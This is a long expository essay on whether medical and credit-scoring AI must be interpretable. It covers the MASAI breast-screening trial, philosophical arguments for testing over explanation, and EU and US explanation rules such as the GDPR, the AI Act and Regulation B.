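The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for this position in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors used both drugs because they had evidence that they worked. A less accurate model misses more diagnoses, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

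A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons once treated breast cancer with extensive operations because they believed removing more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. People who read a model can likewise mistake a plausible pattern for a cause.

In London's view, even the pneumonia networks of the 1990s were not wrong about asthma, because they predicted who would die under normal hospital care, which for asthma patients usually meant intensive care. It would have been a mistake to use those predictions to decide who needed that care. London would therefore allow a model to be used only for the task it was tested on. This restriction is sensible, but someone has to notice that the two tasks differ. The pneumonia researchers noticed because they could read a learned rule that looked wrong.

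In 2021 Durán and Jongsma grounded the position in a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, quote its main claim, that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is right most of the time. A nurse can trust a thermometer for the same reason, without knowing the physics.

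Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly called for rigorous validation rather than explanation in 2021, because they doubted that current explanation methods could help with decisions about individual patients. A heat map might show that a network's prediction depended on one part of a breast scan, but a radiologist who sees nothing wrong there has no reason to accept the prediction. According to *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), Babic and others also favour testing over explanation, with randomised trials for high-risk uses.

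Human experts are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often wrong about their own reasoning and make up reasons afterwards. A radiologist may do this when explaining why a shadow looks malignant. But radiologists don't all make the same mistakes, so a second radiologist can catch some of the first one's. A fault in a single model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it.

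### A choice between two surgeons

Suppose a cancer patient can choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain anything it does, and a human surgeon who cures 80% and can explain their work. Insisting on an explanation seems foolish, because the AI surgeon would cure ten more patients in every 100.

Rudin and Joanna Radin object that this kind of example assumes a gap in accuracy without proving it. The story gives no reason why the better surgeon has to be opaque. If a third surgeon cured 90% of patients and could also explain the operation, nobody would have reason to prefer the opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues quote Rudin and Radin's suggestion that an interpretable model may always be possible and that "we just have not been trying".

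This reply works well for tabular data, where a GAM often predicts as well as boosted trees. It is weaker where researchers have tried to build a readable model and lost accuracy. The readable mammography model AsymMirai, for example, was clearly less accurate than the black box it was derived from. A clinic that has only those two models faces a choice like the patient's, even if someone builds a better readable model later.

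The cure rates may also vary between groups of patients. If the AI surgeon cures 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and 45% of the rest, its overall rate is still 90%. A patient in the smaller group would do better with the human surgeon, if that surgeon cures 80% of both groups. This is also a problem for reliabilism, because a process that is reliable for patients overall can be unreliable for one group. Someone who understood how the AI surgeon worked might guess which patients it is less likely to cure, but would need results from those patients to confirm the guess.

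### Breast screening with and without AI

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, trial, describe how they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. With AI support, screening took four steps:

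1. A commercial program called Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammogram if the score was 9 or lower, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist turned on only at the end of the reading.
4. Radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

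Transpara's code is secret, and its marks show where it found something suspicious but not why. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the results of two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
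| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, and they are often aggressive. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more in their rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly succeeded but did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) still reports a 12% reduction as a finding, while the position paper *European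 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls it nonsignificant.

The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Leaving chance aside, the other 65 would have been diagnosed more than two years later or never. Finding a dangerous cancer early may save a woman's life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. The trial has evidence of both. Radiologists using AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while those without it found six. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade. As Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

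### What the trial leaves open

MASAI compared a black box with no software, so it doesn't show that the software had to be a black box. It also tested a whole procedure, so the gain could have come from the marks or from telling radiologists which mammograms were high-risk. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which radiologists used AI differently and found only 4–5% more cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports gains of about one cancer per 1,000 women in Denmark and Germany, which is closer to MASAI's result, but those studies weren't randomized. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* concludes that the benefit depends on the program and on how a clinic uses it.

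Every mammogram in the trial came from one manufacturer's machines, and the researchers used version 1.7.0 of the program. The program's makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of mammograms in each score band, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. The difference may be harmless, but it shows that scores can shift when a program is used on a new population or with new equipment. Such a shift changes how many women get a second reading under this procedure.

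ecancer quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as calling for continuous monitoring. Monitoring works much better in a large programme than in a single clinic. Suppose an update reduces detection from 6.4 to 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would find about 250 cancers instead of 320, a drop of nearly three standard errors. A clinic that screens 5,000 would find 25 instead of 32, which could easily be chance. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The share of women with each score would reveal some problems within weeks, and anyone can count it without understanding the program, but a stable share doesn't prove that the program still finds cancers.

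A model's problems can go unnoticed even after it is put into use. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when an outside test found an AUC of only 0.63.

The researchers did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women eligible for screening had an immigrant background. Even if they had, the data might not have shown whether AI helped each group. In a group that made up a tenth of the women, the overall detection rates would give about 34 cancers with AI and 26 without, a difference that chance often produces. Radiologists also found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI, 31 compared with 40. That may also be chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. If the model were interpretable, radiologists could check whether it uses the subtle signs of these cancers, but with Transpara they have to wait for more cases.

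The trial can't easily detect a loss of skill either. The same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If using AI had made them worse at reading alone, detection in the control group would have fallen and the AI would have looked better than it was. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. MASAI shows no obvious sign of this, since the control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 in an interim analysis and 5.0 at the end.

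According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI. This seems reasonable where the machines, software and staff resemble those in the trial, as long as someone keeps measuring the results.

### Why an accurate model may not help patients

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London is too quick to assume an accurate model will benefit patients, because a diagnostic model usually helps them only if doctors act on it sensibly. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject advice from a program that outperforms them. Experts are especially prone to this, as are people who have seen the program make a mistake or who find it opaque.

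A less accurate model could do more good if doctors follow it more often. Suppose a black box would prevent ten missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients if doctors always followed it, and a readable model would prevent eight. If doctors follow the black box half the time and the readable model three quarters of the time, the black box prevents five and the readable model six.

An accurate model may bring little benefit in use. In a trial that Sánchez describes, the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, but doctors who could use it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it. Opacity is not an obvious cause, because doctors can get reasons in words from GPT-4 whenever they ask. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's formula followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who couldn't. In the iDAScore trial,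 clinics transferred the embryo with the highest score, so distrust can't explain why the trial failed to show that the network was as good as embryologists.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to MASAI, which measured how radiologists performed when using the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, overruling the program about 400 times, and still found more cancers than were found in the control group. Hatherley and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason to test models in use, but a weaker reason to require models that doctors can interpret.

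Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations don't reproduce a black box's calculation, but argue that they can still give doctors a working understanding of how the model behaves, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiment with heat maps over chest X-rays offers only slight support, because the maps added little to accuracy and clinicians who saw them still did badly when the model was biased. A hospital could test whether explanations help, as it would test any other part of a system, and drop them if they don't.

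Another proposal is to explain the testing rather than each prediction. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation", which gives them reasons to rely on a system in their own setting. For Transpara, it might cover which machines and women the trial included, which version the hospital runs and who checks its results. A radiologist could use this to judge when the trial's evidence stops applying, which a heat map can't show.

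### When other methods can check the answer

Rudin told AIhub in an interview that black boxes are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where people can check or correct the output afterwards. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a convincing case against medical black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

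Doboszewski and Elder use an example from astronomy to develop the idea of checking. To photograph a black hole, astronomers combine signals from radio telescopes around the world. The telescopes sample so little of the incoming signal that very different pictures fit the data equally well. A neural network could produce a picture quickly, but Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods can independently check the result. In those cases, they see little need for an interpretable model.

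One example is a search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble telescope. Researchers used 1,488 asteroid trails marked by volunteers to train a network that nobody could inspect. It flagged 2,487 new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them. Although they did not confirm almost a third, the network was still useful because experts could look at each image themselves.

PRIMO, a method for sharpening pictures of black holes, uses a fairly transparent algorithm, but it was trained on about 30,000 simulated images. Almost none of the standard simulations of this kind reproduce how much the brightness of the black hole at the center of our galaxy varies, and scientists don't know why. A transparent method can therefore inherit errors from training data that nobody fully understands.

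By this standard, breast screening has only a partial check. A radiologist can look at a marked area and reject it, but one who sees a low score before reading the mammogram can't check that score independently. The researchers showed the scores deliberately, hoping that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A programme could test for this by sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist who hasn't seen the scores, though this would use up some of the time saved.

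### What the explanation is for

People want explanations for different purposes, and a trial serves some of them much better than others.

Post-hoc explanations are often enough for finding bugs, because a developer can follow up a suspicious heat map by changing the image and running the model again. Rudin prefers an interpretable model, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Outcome evidence may show that a model is failing at one hospital, but not why.

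An auditor checking whether a model works as well for women as for men needs its error rates for both. London and Ghassemi's team ask for this kind of outcome evidence. An explanation from the seller is a poor substitute, because researchers have built models for which the explanation methods LIME and SHAP give misleading results. According to HealthExec, Babic and others also doubt that post-hoc explanations improve accountability much.

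A defendant who wants to contest a score gains little from learning that it is right about most people. Recalculating the score can fix an error caused by a wrong entry on the form, but Rudin and her colleagues hold that the defendant needs a public, readable formula to object to the model itself. A post-hoc explanation might lead the defendant to argue against a reason the model never used.

**Giving advice.** A rejected borrower who asks what to change can use a counterfactual explanation, such as "with one fewer missed payment, the bank would have lent the money". The bank can confirm this by running the model, without anyone having to read the rest of it. A patient who asks how to lower the risk of heart disease needs to know what causes it. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend SHAP or LIME to explain why a patient received a certain prediction, but warn that these explanations describe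 associations, not causes. A readable model has the same limit, so advice to the patient needs evidence from trials or other studies of causes.

Even an imperfect explanation can help scientists make discoveries, because they can test the ideas it suggests before relying on them. Doboszewski and Elder cite Meskhidze's argument that cosmologists have gained understanding from black boxes by using them alongside simulations whose physics they already know. If a heat map suggested that iDAScore gave higher scores to embryos with some unfamiliar feature, researchers could check whether that feature predicts births at another clinic.

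## What kind of explanation do laws and regulators ask for?

The European Union and the United States both require lenders to explain automated refusals, but neither requires them to use an interpretable model. A lender can use boosted trees as long as it accurately explains why it rejected the applicant. Rudin and Afnan's team have proposed stricter rules about the choice of model.

### One refused loan, two models

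Suppose a lender turns down an applicant. The table shows how a scoring system and a set of boosted trees might each reach this result from the same four facts. The last column gives SHAP values for the predicted risk of default.

| Fact about the applicant | Scoring system | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment in the past year | 0 of 4 points | +4 percentage points |
| Uses 80% of available credit | 0 of 3 | +3 |
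| One year at the current address | 0 of 1 | +2 |
| Five years in the same job | 2 of 2 | −1 |
| Result | 2 points (5 needed) | 6% average + 8 = 14% (limit 11%) |

In the scoring system, a clean payment record would have added 4 points, and using less than half of the available credit would have added 3. Either change would have been enough for a loan.

With the boosted trees, the lender has to rerun the model to find out what would have changed the decision. Suppose the rerun gives a risk of 12% without the missed payment and 9% with less than half the credit in use. Then only lower credit use would have brought the applicant under the limit. Subtracting the SHAP values from the original 14% gives 10% for a clean payment record and 11% for lower credit use, which would have suggested that only the clean record would have been enough.

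### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

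Rudin objected that the GDPR required only an explanation, without making clear whether it had to be accurate, complete or faithful. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this question. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

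An expert for the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. For a scoring system, that would mean disclosing most of the points table. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the explanation.

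The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, and a company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

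The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation has to be faithful to the model. A surrogate that matches a model's scores by using race when the model uses only age would not meet this requirement. But the court did not say how closely an approximation has to match the model, and the customer usually can't check. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases.

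Under this ruling, either lender could send the applicant a list of the four facts it used and a sentence about what would have changed the result. The lender with the scoring system would write that a clean payment record or lower credit use would have led to a loan, while the lender with boosted trees would mention only lower credit use. A list of SHAP values alone would be a poor substitute because it would point the applicant towards the wrong change.

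The first lender could also print the points table so that the applicant could check the sum, but the ruling does not clearly require this. An applicant may therefore learn no more from a lender with a readable model than from one with a black box.

The duty can also fall on a credit agency. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the judgment did not settle how much the agency has to explain.

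### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, being aware of automation bias and overriding the system's output. Neither article prescribes a type of model. A developer could argue that clear instructions, test results and a chart of SHAP values are enough, and regulators have not yet decided how much more to require.

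These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to credit assessment and the later one to medical devices.

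Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a model's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

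The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 86 has no practical effect until the rules for classifying systems apply, because no system counts as high-risk before then. The European Commission explained this in *AI Omnibus* (2025) when it proposed the delay.

Some lenders may be exempt from these duties for longer. If a system is already on the market in December 2027, the Act will apply to its developers and users only after a significant change in its design. As worded, this exemption seems to cover Article 86. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

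Suppose a loan officer refuses the applicant in 2028 after looking at a newly introduced model's output. With the scoring system, the officer could explain that the applicant had 2 of the 5 points needed and lost most of the rest on the missed payment and credit use. With boosted trees, the officer could report a predicted risk of 14%, a limit of 11% and the same main factors. The applicant could check the points but would have to trust the 14% figure. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

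Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. If a clinic ranked a couple's embryos with software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the article would give the couple no right to an explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to a passage quoted on BankersOnline, lenders cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

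The commentary does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Both lenders in the example could therefore send the same notice:

- missed payment
- share of available credit in use
- length of residence.

The applicant would not learn from this notice that a longer stay at the same address would not have been enough under the scoring system, or that a clean payment record would not have been enough under the boosted trees. European law requires more on this point.

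The accuracy requirement is harder to meet with a black box than with a scoring system, where a lender can read directly how many points an applicant lost on each factor. With boosted trees, the lender has to rely on SHAP or another method to find the principal reasons, and different methods can rank the factors differently. The commentary has no exception for explanations that are right only most of the time.

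If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, according to a summary of rules by the Federal Reserve Board (2011). The lender may list a fifth factor if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB had given more specific guidance to lenders who use complex algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the principle, a lender can't excuse a failure to give reasons by calling its technology too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample refusal forms. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

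They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by a consumer law organisation, notes that the bureau did not question their content. The withdrawal removed an explicit warning about black boxes but did not repeal Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give accurate reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile from August 2026 still includes a sample form with a section for the principal reasons.

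### Medical software

American law gives developers of some medical software a reason to make it understandable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic programs as medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain programs that advise clinicians if they meet several conditions. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the program. A short scoring system can meet this condition easily, but a neural network would need a good explanation of how it reached its recommendation.

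The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a network that reads mammograms needs FDA review whether or not it is interpretable. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic where available, which allows black-box models.

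### Rules about the model itself

Rudin proposes banning the deployment of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such cases might count as false advertising. Rudin expects the ban to rule out commercial models for predicting reoffending and possibly some credit scores, but concedes that if it applied too broadly, companies might stay out of fields where machine learning could help.

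Rudin also suggests a weaker duty, under which an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The organisation would then have to try building an interpretable model, and buyers could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

Afnan and colleagues similarly propose that regulators of embryo selection either forbid black boxes where interpretable models perform similarly, or require developers to also consider and trial the next-best interpretable model. They want binding law because fertility medicine relies heavily on "good practice" rules, which clinics can break without legal penalty.

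### Proving that two models are equally good

Rudin would require the company that sells a black box to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, but no company can prove this. It can show only that the interpretable models it tried were less accurate, and it has little reason to try hard to find a better one. A lender could fit one small decision tree, report that it was three percentage points less accurate, and keep its boosted trees. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every comparison on tabular data to include an Explainable Boosting Machine and an optimised scoring system, and by letting outsiders submit their own models.

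The regulator would also have to define "equally well". In the study of hard-to-place kidneys, a decision tree was right in 78.8% of cases and XGBoost in 81.5%. A rule that treated models within two points of each other as equal would allow XGBoost, while a three-point margin would ban it. The right margin depends on how much harm a mistake does, so a single margin is unlikely to suit both kidneys and small loans.

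A narrow margin takes a lot of data to test. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and in 10% of cases one is right and the other wrong. For an 80% chance of showing that the interpretable model is at most one percentage point worse, using a 95% confidence interval, the number of test cases is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800.

A large bank has that many past loans, but a fertility clinic has fewer transfers. With 1,000 cases, the interval would extend about two points either way, and the test would probably be inconclusive. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof. The black box would be banned if the company had to show that it was better, but would stay if a challenger had to show that the interpretable model was good enough.

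The choice of data can also decide the result. In Berntsen's study of embryos, a neural network's AUC was 0.03 higher than a readable formula's across all embryos, but only 0.01 higher among those that clinics had transferred. A company could pick whichever comparison suited it. A lender's records have a different limitation, because they show repayment only for people who received a loan. The fairest test would use recent local cases that neither model's developer had seen and fix the measure of accuracy in advance.

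The reporting duty avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to declare the models equal. A hospital could accept a one-point loss of accuracy that a bank could refuse. Rudin expects the risk of criticism would make companies build their interpretable models carefully, but critics can't do much without the data. Afnan and colleagues also want developers to publish their code and data, with safeguards for patients' privacy. Outsiders could then try to build a better interpretable model.

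The work required would vary a great deal. A lender could fit several interpretable models to its existing table of data in a few days. A developer of image software might have to design a new network or pay experts to label thousands of images. The trial that Afnan's team wants would take still more work, since it would have to screen about 1,050 patients even if it randomised only those for whom the two models disagree.
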